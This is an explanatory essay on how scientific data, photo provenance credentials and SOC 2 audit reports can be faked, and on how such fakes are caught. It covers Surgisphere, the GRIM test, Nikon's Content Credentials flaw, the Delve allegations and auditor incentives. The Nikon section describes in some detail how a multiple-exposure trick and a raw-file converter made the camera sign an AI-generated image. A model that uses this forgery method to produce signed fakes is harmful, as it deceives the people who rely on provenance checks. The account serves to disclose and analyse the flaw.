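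Watson told the BMJ that the correction dealt with only one of the ten concerns. The correction also showed how easily the owner of hidden data can repair a failed consistency check, since the new Australian total of 63 patients no longer contradicted anything.

### The audit and the retractions

Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel arranged an independent audit, with Desai's consent. On 2 June The Lancet warned readers of serious scientific questions about the study and said it expected the audit's results "shortly". The same day, Rubin (2020), editor of the New England Journal, published a similar warning there, *Expression of Concern*.

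The reviewers wanted the full dataset, Surgisphere's contracts with its clients and the full report of an audit against international (ISO) standards. Surgisphere refused to transfer any of these to the reviewers' servers, citing client agreements and confidentiality, and the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020), which Desai did not sign, that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

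Both retractions came on 4 June (some records date The Lancet's to 5 June). The Lancet paper had been out for 13 days and the New England Journal paper for 34. The WHO had decided on 3 June to resume its hydroxychloroquine trial, after a committee reviewed the deaths recorded so far.

Surgisphere's first refusal, to Watson, was weak evidence, because an honest company with private medical records might have refused too. Its refusal to the auditors was much stronger evidence, because a company with 671 cooperating hospitals could have asked one of them to confirm its contract. It could also have released totals for each hospital, the minimum that Watson and colleagues had asked for, without handing over any patient's record.

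Reporters asked the hospitals instead. The Guardian found several Australian hospitals that had not worked with Surgisphere, and NHS Scotland told the Financial Times that it had no contract with the company. Richard Horton, The Lancet's editor, later called the paper "a fabrication". But the auditors never examined the database, so the retractions themselves show only that the authors could not vouch for it.

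On 5 June the investigators running RECOVERY, a large randomised British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* records. The Lancet paper was right that the drug did not help. RECOVERY's result is not evidence that Surgisphere's patients existed, but someone who judged the database by whether its conclusion held up might have given it partial credit.

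### The GRIM test

Most of the checks on Surgisphere needed an official count for comparison. *The GRIM Test* (2017), by Nick Brown and James Heathers, describes a check that needs only the paper being checked. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that their mean answer was 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 3.47 by 28 gives 97.16, so the only totals worth trying are 97 and 98:

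97 / 28 = 3.464…, which rounds to 3.46

98 / 28 = 3.50

No set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 3.47. The paper's mean, its number of people or its description of the answers must be wrong.

The test works because possible means are spaced 1/n apart, where n is the number of answers. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean typed in at random would pass about 28% of the time. Ten such means would all pass only about three times in a million, so a table of carelessly invented means is very likely to fail somewhere.

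The test gets weaker as the number of answers grows. With 100 or more, every mean to two decimal places is possible. A score that averages three questions counts as three answers per person, so 28 people give 84 answers, and a random mean passes 84% of the time. The test is no use for an average over Surgisphere's 96,032 patients, or for measurements such as weight that don't come in whole units.

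Brown and Heathers applied the GRIM test to 71 psychology papers and found at least one apparently impossible mean in 36 of them. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. A failure rate that high suggests most failures come from ordinary mistakes, such as making a typing error or failing to account for a missing answer. A failed GRIM test is therefore good evidence that something in the paper is wrong, but much weaker evidence of fraud.

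Other checks use the same idea. Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten, Sacha Epskamp and colleagues, recalculates a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect) from the other numbers printed with it. SPRITE, by Heathers and others, searches for sets of answers that would produce a reported mean and standard deviation, so readers can see whether any look realistic.

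All these methods miss a forger who invents the raw data first. If he types 28 made-up whole-number answers into a spreadsheet and has it calculate the mean, the result passes GRIM because it is the mean of 28 whole numbers. The p-values and standard deviations will also be consistent with the data. The invented records may still be unrealistic, with repeated rows or ages that don't fit the illnesses, but a reader needs the individual records to see that.

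### A study of AI in an unnamed laboratory

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. He described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for designing new materials to its research teams in random order, so he could compare teams that had it with teams still waiting.

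He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists almost doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. Economists had very little evidence of this kind about AI and research. Two of the most prominent economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, praised the work in the Wall Street Journal. Acemoglu had won a Nobel prize that autumn.

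The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that a computer scientist with experience in materials research had approached Acemoglu and Autor that January. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review.

On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site and from the journal considering it, and said the author was no longer at MIT.

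MIT has not published the evidence behind this conclusion, citing student privacy law and its own policies. In its statement, MIT didn't say whether the company took part, whether a dataset existed or whether anyone invented the results. Outsiders can read the paper and MIT's verdict, but they have to trust that the evidence supports the verdict. They have some reason to, since a university gains little by disowning a celebrated paper from its own department.

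The public learned of the doubts about Toner-Rodgers's paper after about six months, compared with less than a week for the Lancet paper. One likely reason is that Surgisphere's tables gave places and dates, which anyone could compare with official counts. Toner-Rodgers named no company, so nobody could check his data against public records. The doubts came from someone who knew the field well enough to find the story itself unlikely. Acemoglu and Autor are expert judges of an economics paper, but their reputations were weaker evidence about what happens in a materials laboratory.

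### Fabrications nobody has caught

Both cases came to light because somebody's checks worked. A fabrication that passes every check stays in the literature as an ordinary paper, so exposed frauds alone make the checks look better than they are.

The objection is right that these cases can't show how often outsiders succeed. They do show that famous endorsers can all be relying on data that none of them has examined, and that outsiders can sometimes discover a problem from published figures.

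Detecting the problems with Surgisphere's data seems to have depended partly on careless errors and on the attention the papers attracted. If the original table had listed 63 Australians, the Australian comparison would have found no discrepancy. The Turkish figures could have been checked from 1 May, but the letter about them came only after the Lancet paper had stopped trials around the world. On its own, a reassuring paper about blood pressure drugs might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

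A better estimate requires someone to check a whole batch of papers, including those nobody had accused. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, did this in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. Where he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, he judged that 67 of 153 trials (44%) contained false data. Where he had only the manuscript and its summary tables, he found false data in 6 of 373 (2%).

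The two groups are not directly comparable, because the journal sometimes asked for spreadsheets when it was already suspicious, and Carlisle's verdicts were his own judgements. But even if false data were only a third as common in the trials without spreadsheets, about 55 of those 373 trials would have contained it, and he would have missed 49 of them.

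## A Nikon camera that signed a fake photograph

Surgisphere's endorsers vouched for records they had never seen. Camera makers have tried to avoid this weakness by having the camera itself sign each photograph as it saves the file. Nikon gave one of its cameras this ability in late August 2025. About a week later, a photographer showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

### What a Content Credential contains

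Nikon used Content Credentials, a system of signed records for photographs, video and other media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, writes its technical standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe and others founded in 2019, promotes the standard and offers free tools for reading the records.

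Each record, called a manifest, is a list of statements about a file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these statements cover the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A camera might record its model, settings and the time. Editing software can then add that someone cropped the picture.

The manifest includes a hash of the image, and the camera signs the manifest with a secret key. A program called a validator later checks the hash and the signature to see whether anyone has altered the picture since.

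The hash may not cover the whole file. The standard lets a signer leave out some parts, for example so that a photographer can delete her location later. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left GPS coordinates out of the hash. When they changed the location on a signed photograph, a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

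A validator also has to find out whose key signed the manifest. A certificate authority vouches for the key, as one does for a website that shows a padlock in the browser. C2PA introduced its trust list of approved authorities with version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). The validator follows the chain from the camera's certificate to the authority behind it, then checks whether that authority is on the list.

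*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that valid provenance data, like any signed record, does not prove that content is true, and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. The researchers work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they have little reason to understate what the system can do.

### When the record is missing

Anyone can remove a Content Credential by taking a screenshot. Most ways of uploading a picture to a website also strip it, as does saving the picture in another format. Even if the manifest survives a format change, its hash no longer matches the file, although the picture looks the same.

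One remedy is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image that carries an identification number. A validator can use the number to look up a stored copy of the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive changes that destroy the manifest.

A missing credential should worry a reader more when credentials are common. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of genuine photographs and 1% of fakes reach readers with credentials attached. A missing credential then lowers the probability that a photograph is genuine from 50% to 49%. If 90% of genuine photographs had credentials, a missing one would lower it to 9%. Credentials would then be much more useful, but a witness whose old phone can't attach them would be less likely to be believed. The World Privacy Forum has warned that missing C2PA data can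 count against a picture.

### The multiple-exposure flaw

Nikon released version 2.00 of the Z6III's firmware (its built-in software) on 27 August 2025, making the camera the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust. Owners registered with Nikon and loaded a certificate onto the camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* notes that Nikon described the feature as a beta, though it was open to the public.

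Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6IIIs, found a way around the camera's C2PA feature using the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture. The first shot can be a file already on the memory card. Horshack described in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* how he used a file from his other Z6III, which had no certificate. The certified camera did not check where the file came from.

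He took the second shot with the lens cap on. In the blending mode he chose, the camera keeps the brighter of the two shots at each point, so the black second shot changed nothing. The camera saved what was in effect a copy of the first picture and signed it as a photo it had taken.

Horshack's first signed fake was a photograph of a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack". The Content Authenticity Initiative's online validator accepted it. By itself, this test gave forgers little new ability, since anyone could already photograph a screen with a certified camera. But Horshack suspected he could also insert an image made entirely on a computer.

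He did so later in September. He wrote software that converts an ordinary image into Nikon's raw file format, and used it to make the camera sign a picture, generated by Google's Gemini, of a pug flying a commercial jet. Horshack explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* that this time the camera had signed a digital copy of the AI image rather than a photograph of a screen, so an examiner could not look for glare or the grid of a display. The colours were odd, which he blamed on his own rough colour conversion.

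Nikon had already confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. Later that month, it told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension.

The camera's signature on the pug picture was valid, but the manifest was already false when the camera signed it, because it presented the picture as a photograph taken by that camera. Horshack did not break any cryptography or extract the secret key, and nobody altered the picture after the camera signed it.

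Young and colleagues recommend putting secure enclaves in cameras, because they think an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. But an enclave that protected only the key would still have signed the pug image. To prevent the trick, the enclave would also have to confirm that the image came from the sensor, including when the photographer uses a feature that loads an old file.

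### A certificate in Leica's name

An earlier fake involved the Leica M11-P, which went on sale in October 2023 as the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Soon afterwards, a technology writer made his own certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG". He copied some data from a real M11-P photograph and used the certificate to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a Nintendo toy. Adobe's validation website listed Leica as the signer and displayed its red logo beside the picture. The site seemed to check only whether the certificate contained the company's name.

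The writer's certificate was like a driver's licence printed at home. He could put any name on it, but he could not produce an approved authority's signature. A validator that uses a trust list would therefore catch the forgery.

Horshack's pug image was more like a licence issued by the real office but with the wrong date of birth. His camera had a real Nikon certificate, so a validator that looked up the issuer would find Nikon. A trust list can confirm a signer's identity, but it cannot detect a false statement from that signer.

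### Cancelling the certificates

An issuer that learns it can no longer rely on a certificate can revoke it, or cancel it before it expires. Validators that check for revocation should then reject signatures made with that certificate.

Nikon revoked all its certificates because a valid signature did not show whether someone had used the trick. It told customers by email that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". If a news photographer had covered a protest with her Z6III that week, she could no longer use the credentials to show that her pictures were genuine. She could still offer her raw files, the frames before and after each picture, and her editor's word, none of which required a Content Credential.

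An issuer can sometimes spare honest users by revoking only signatures made after a certain date. C2PA supports this with trusted timestamps, which are statements of the time signed by an outside service. If a thief stole a key on 10 September, for example, photographs signed on 9 September could remain valid. A cutoff date would not have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

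The software company Camera Bits says in PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) that most cameras that sign photographs lack trusted timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that they could replace the timestamp on a signed picture without validators detecting the change, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

Revocation also depends on owners connecting their cameras to Nikon's online service. A Z6III deleted its certificate when it connected, but a camera that stayed offline could keep signing new pictures. According to Nikon's manual, a camera that has not reconnected since a revocation will still display its certificate as valid.

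Many validators had the same problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available software could check for revocation but didn't by default. With the check turned on, Horshack's signed pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to turn the check on by default.

Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with his Z6III. Adobe's Inspect tool called the signature valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, called it invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, about two months after Nikon's email announced it.)

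C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. In the method it allows, the validator looks up a single certificate, so whoever handles the lookup may learn whose pictures someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids. Everyone would download the same list, so the download wouldn't reveal which certificate a viewer was checking. An offline viewer would still have to rely on the last copy she had downloaded.

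C2PA also lets the signer store evidence that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so the signature on an old photograph can remain valid long after the certificate expires. But this evidence doesn't protect against flaws discovered later. Horshack signed the pug image before Nikon revoked his certificate, so a status saved when he signed it would have shown the certificate as valid.

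A genuine photograph can stop passing validation even if its certificate has not been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A strict validator may therefore reject genuine old photographs, but relaxing its checks would mean accepting the fake picture of the pug.

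### Content Credentials in late 2026

Nikon promised to announce when its service would resume, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In May, Docma's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* still described Nikon as working on C2PA functions.

Other manufacturers have gone ahead with similar systems. In May, Canon (2026) introduced one for news organisations that adds trusted timestamps, though the company warns that the recorded capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong. On 2 December, Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) can check whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen.

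Sony's service also lets photographers share a report online, which helps when a social network has stripped the credential. The service costs money, and Digitec's *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos* notes that it cannot check pictures from other makers' cameras or images already posted on social networks. Google's current Pixel phones add credentials by default to every photograph taken with the camera app.

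C2PA now has a conformance programme that approves products and lists them publicly. It had a limited launch in June 2025, before the Nikon case, and was fully running later that summer, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. In February 2026 the certificate authority SSL.com announced that it was the first publicly trusted authority to issue production-ready certificates under the programme.

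The new programme has not completely replaced the old system. C2PA stopped adding to its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but the Content Authenticity Initiative says that validators may still use it, and that pictures signed while their certificates were valid will always count as valid under the old rules. Two validators may therefore give different results for the same picture because they use different lists.

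C2PA says that approved products meet strict technical and security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues disagree, writing that approval rests largely on what manufacturers report about themselves and that nobody examines the products' source code. They based their full analysis on an early version of the programme, 0.1. Young and colleagues report that the programme now enforces security levels for certificates, which would let a validator distinguish a well-protected device from a poorly protected one.

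Nikon's own report on the Z6III would probably not have included the flaw, since Nikon presumably did not know about it at launch. An outsider whose job was to make the camera sign someone else's picture would have had a better chance of finding it. After the Nikon case, heise online's *Photo news* suggested that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative should test new firmware together for such gaps, even if this delayed new cameras.

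AI companies' image generators use the same system to attach credentials stating that AI made the picture, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required the companies to mark generated content, as TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity* (2026) reports. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, so it does not show how many items arrived with a working credential.

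Young and colleagues describe a California law that will require large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. This could reduce how often social networks strip the data, but it would not prevent someone from removing it by taking a screenshot before uploading.

A credential labeling a picture as AI-made is usually good evidence that it is, because a hoaxer who wants people to believe the picture would remove the label. But someone who wants to discredit a real photograph has a reason to add one. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making an authentic picture appear synthetic or a synthetic one appear authentic.

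### Does a signature deter forgers?

Defenders of Content Credentials can reply that no security system is perfect, and that signatures still make forgery harder and forgers easier to trace. heise online's column adds that readers should consider who took a picture, where and when. A picture of the American president means little if an unknown person photographed it from a monitor in a small town, but it is more credible if a well-known agency photographer took it outside the White House.

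Horshack's fake took more money and skill than an ordinary AI image. He used two cameras, each priced at about $2,700 in the United States, and had to understand Nikon's file format well enough to write his own converter. This would put off most casual hoaxers. But he planned to release the converter for free, so while the flaw remained open, the next forger would have needed the cameras but not the expertise. A few thousand dollars would be a small obstacle for someone trying to influence an election or support a large insurance claim.

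When signatures become easier to forge, they can quickly become weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that one genuine photograph in 20 has a valid signature, compared with one fake in 10,000. If a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake before anyone checks it, a valid signature raises the probability that it is genuine to 99.8%. If free software increases the share of signed fakes to one in 100, the same signature raises that probability to only 83%. In Nikon's case, heise online thought that few fakes had resulted from the flaw, partly because hardly anyone used the system yet.

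Horshack wrote his name on the pug picture, so the Nikon case did not really test whether a signature can identify a forger. Nikon could presumably have traced his certificate to a registered customer. But a forger who wanted to hide could have borrowed or stolen a camera, and the certificate would then have led to the camera's owner.

Tracing also starts only once someone knows that a picture is fake. Nikon could not identify the false pictures, so it revoked everyone's certificates rather than only the ones behind those pictures.

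Traceability is more useful inside a news agency, where the picture editor knows who has each camera and a photographer caught faking would probably lose her job. The signature makes it harder for an outsider to pass off a picture as hers, and her reputation gives the editor a reason to believe what the picture shows. If a signed picture comes from a stranger, the editor has only the camera's record and has to judge by other means whether the scene is genuine.

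## Delve: audit reports said to be written before the audit

A company choosing a software supplier often can't search the supplier's servers, so it asks for an auditor's report. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the supplier protects the data it holds.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells software for passing such audits, of filling in the auditors' conclusions before any audit took place. Delve denies this, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations by late 2026.

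### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2. A company lists its controls, the measures it says it takes to keep data safe, such as encrypting laptops or cancelling the passwords of people who leave. The auditor judges whether those controls are adequate and tests whether the company carries them out. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report covers how they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months according to Patrick McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre*.

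McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who was once a compliance officer under American health privacy law, gives an example of such a test. The auditor asks how many people left the company during the period, and the company answers 117. She picks nine of them herself and asks when each one returned their laptop. The company doesn't know in advance which people she will pick, so it can't correct only those records.

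DeepDelver (2026) explains in *Delve* who writes each part of an audit report. The company describes its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. It also supplies the list of controls, often with help from a platform such as Delve. The auditor has to write the tests, the result of each test and the overall opinion, because whoever runs the controls can't also vouch for them.

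Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) licensed by a state board may sign a SOC 2 report. According to the website SOC2Auditors, a report from an unlicensed firm has no legal standing.

### Why AI companies' customers rely on it

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI company's transcription service. The hospital's patient recordings will be stored on machines it can't inspect, and the AI company can't let every customer's engineers look through its network. For a SOC 2 report, one auditor inspects it on behalf of all the customers, and the company keeps its internal details private. The report covers only how the company handles data, so it is no evidence that the transcriptions are accurate.

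McKenzie explains that a large firm that wants to pass its own audit often promises that all its suppliers have SOC 2 reports, so it asks each supplier for one, and those suppliers ask theirs. Purchasing software now sends the request automatically. A startup may first hear of SOC 2 when a $15,000 trial contract depends on it, and its founders then look for the quickest and cheapest way to get a report.

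DeepDelver, who claims to work for a startup that was once a Delve customer, found that quite a few large companies never opened the startup's audit report. Others asked follow-up questions, and the startup lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly.

### The leaked drafts

In December 2025 a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email linking to a spreadsheet, each row of which linked to a draft audit report. A few days later, Delve's chief executive wrote to customers that the email's accusations were false and that their reports were still valid. He also confirmed that someone at Delve had made the spreadsheet public by mistake and that it contained links to draft reports. His confirmation matters because an anonymous leak could be a forgery, and Delve had no reason to admit to a document that did not exist.

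DeepDelver and several other customers then compared the files. They counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the 494, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The figure in McKenzie's description of the reports as "99.8% identical" is the share of reports that contain a particular sentence, not the share of text they have in common.

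According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor couldn't test the same four controls because the events that would trigger them had never happened. Supposedly, no company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change among its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control was about having insurance against cyberattacks, but the conclusion given was that no attack had occurred, which doesn't show whether the company was insured.

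Some drafts were also for customers who had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. According to DeepDelver, these drafts already contained the tests, their results and the auditor's final opinion. One report had an audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

### Delve's denial

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve rejects the accusations. It says its software collects information and helps customers put controls in place, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve says overlapping text is normal because many platforms use a fixed list of controls drawn from the standards. It also says the auditors supply the templates.

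DeepDelver had also accused Delve of giving customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve replies that these are templates for customers to correct and complete.

According to Delve's response, customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls. So a draft exists before the tests, as DeepDelver claims. Delve does not say whether that draft already includes the auditor's conclusions, which is the main question.

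### What shared templates can explain

McKenzie finds the accusations credible but agrees that CPAs and security consultants both rely heavily on templates. Hundreds of honest reports from one platform would probably share sentences, including badly written ones, because copying a template also copies its mistakes. The most widely circulated figure, 493 out of 494, is therefore weak evidence of fraud, with a likelihood ratio (see the first section) close to 1.

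| Finding | Can shared templates explain it? |
|---|---|
| One sentence in 493 of 494 reports | Yes |
| The same grammatical mistake in 492 reports | Yes |
| Conclusions already present before the customer described its systems | Only if auditors did the tests later and rewrote the conclusions where necessary |
| No lost customers in any of 259 reports | Only if these were placeholders that auditors later replaced |
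| A conclusion about attacks beside the insurance control, 259 times | Yes as a mistake in a template, but an auditor who did the test should have corrected it |
| The wrong firm's licence number | Yes as a copying mistake, though only one report had it |

A template can supply the question "Did the company lose any customers?" for every report, but not the answer. The objection therefore doesn't explain the findings about answers: the conclusions written before the facts, the four results that never varied, and the insurance test that nobody corrected.

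The accusation holds only if the final reports match the drafts. DeepDelver compared the draft for a company called Ziina with its published report and found that only the auditor's digital signature had been added. The article makes the same claim about every other company in the spreadsheet but shows the comparison for only a few. That broader claim is the weakest part of the accusation and one of the easiest to test, since any customer can compare its own draft with its final report.

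Delve and the auditors could also respond with records of the audit work. McKenzie points out that real audits produce billing records, requests for more evidence, and emails about missing laptops. Confidentiality might prevent Delve from publishing a customer's file, but the auditors could release totals, such as the average hours spent per report. Surgisphere's refusal to show its auditors even a contract counted against it for a similar reason.

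Both main critics, DeepDelver and McKenzie, may have a commercial interest in the dispute. Delve suggests that the attack came from a competitor, and McKenzie would not be surprised if DeepDelver had ties to one. McKenzie's podcast has run ads for Vanta, which he acknowledges may compete with Delve. These possible motives are a reason to check the claims about private conversations and sales calls, for which readers have only DeepDelver's word. Those motives matter less for the counts, which anyone with the leaked files can repeat.

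### Why one customer could not see the pattern

Suppose, generously, that 95% of startups keep all their customers for three months. A buyer who reads in one report that the supplier lost no customers in that time has no reason to be suspicious. The chance that the same statement is true in all of 20 reports from unconnected companies is about 36%, and for 259 reports it is about two in a million.

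McKenzie makes a similar estimate for staff. Assuming about 5,000 employees across the companies and an annual departure rate of 8%, he calculates roughly 100 departures in three months. Most of these would not count, because the control covered significant changes among key people. Even so, it would be strange if none of 259 companies had replaced a senior manager.

SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a buyer normally sees only those of its own suppliers. This protects the suppliers' network diagrams, but it also prevents buyers from comparing reports more widely, which would expose copied conclusions. A careful buyer might notice the odd answer about insurance in a single report, but would probably take it for a clerical error.

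Delve and an audit firm that signed hundreds of the reports could have compared them without a leak. A large company with dozens of suppliers on the platform could also have compared those suppliers' reports.

Part of the pattern was visible on the public "trust pages" that Delve hosts, where its customers list their security controls. DeepDelver collected 322 of these pages and found that 321 listed the same 51 controls. Delve's explanation would account for the shared list, but DeepDelver also alleges that the pages showed every control as complete before the customer had done any work.

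Comparing the reports can expose copied text, but a more careful fabricator could avoid copying. Software could write into one report in twenty that the company had lost a customer, and a language model could word each report differently. The 259 reports would then look like 259 separate audits. To catch the fabrication, someone would have to choose a company and check whether it had really lost a customer.

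A single Delve customer could still have taken the low price as a warning. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for a SOC 2 audit, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a customer's systems. McKenzie estimates that 200 hours of testing alone would normally cost tens of thousands of dollars in the United States. DeepDelver alleges that the company received only an automated scan. But buyers who later relied on the report would not have known what it cost.

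### The legal position

The reported consequences have come mainly from business partners. *The Delve Scandal*, published by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, says that Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed Delve, reportedly asked Delve to leave.

Reports of lawsuits need more careful reading. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says a class action followed but doesn't name the defendant. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes one filed in California on 1 April 2026 against Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, after hackers obtained personal data. The suit accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. A breach can't by itself show that an audit was fake, because properly audited companies get hacked too.

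Delve's customers may carry much of the legal risk. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be held liable. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that at least one public company had apparently relied on a Delve report to advertise its SOC 2 status in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

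Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published the day after the accusations appeared, states that the company's security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. As a customer, Scape could know this about its own systems, but it could not know whether the auditor had examined them. An honest customer may therefore have good security and a worthless report, much as honest Nikon photographers lost their proof when Nikon revoked its certificates. A SOC 2 report is harder to cancel than a certificate, because buyers keep copies and have no central list to check them against.

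The AICPA has focused on the auditors. Firms in its programme must have another accountant review their work every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (May 2026) describes guidance for reviewers to look for problems that come with higher volumes of SOC 2 work. The certification company CertPro reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from 1 June and wants auditors to adapt their tests to each organisation. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January.

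A peer reviewer who compared ten reports from one firm could spot repeated conclusions. But reviews are three years apart, and a firm that signs hundreds of reports a year can issue many in between. The firm also normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the review has some of the same conflict of interest as the audit.

### When the audited company pays

A company that needs a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own auditor. It wants a clean report quickly, so an auditor who finds problems may lose the next job to one who doesn't.

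Concern for their reputation should discourage auditors from signing reports written before the audit, but only if the people who rely on the reports pay attention to who signed them. A purchasing system that records only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report does not reward careful auditors. Blake Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, blames the industry for turning the report into a box to tick, though he says he has not verified the allegations.

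Companies with poor security also have the most to gain from a lenient auditor. A credential that is easy to get may therefore attract those it was meant to exclude, which economists call adverse selection.

Benjamin Edelman (2011) measured the effect in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*. He studied privacy seals, the badges that websites paid to display to gain visitors' trust. He assessed the sites' trustworthiness using independent data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up with fresh email addresses to check what mail arrived. SiteAdvisor marked down sites that spread spyware or sent floods of junk mail.

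Edelman found that 5.4% of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have considered the site about twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which he did to check whether it arose because large shops are more likely both to buy seals and to send junk mail.

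By contrast, sites with the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, which had stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. A seal that applicants pay for can still be useful if the issuer rejects enough of them.

TRUSTe later faced an accusation similar to the one against Delve's auditors. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly recheck of certified sites more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. A seal renewed without the recheck is a forged credential in the sense used here, even though the real issuer supplied it.

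### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of what happens when somebody changes who pays the auditor, which Edelman's comparison can't show. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

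The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

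Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. As with Delve's reports, a single false reading would have looked normal, and the pattern was visible only across many factories.

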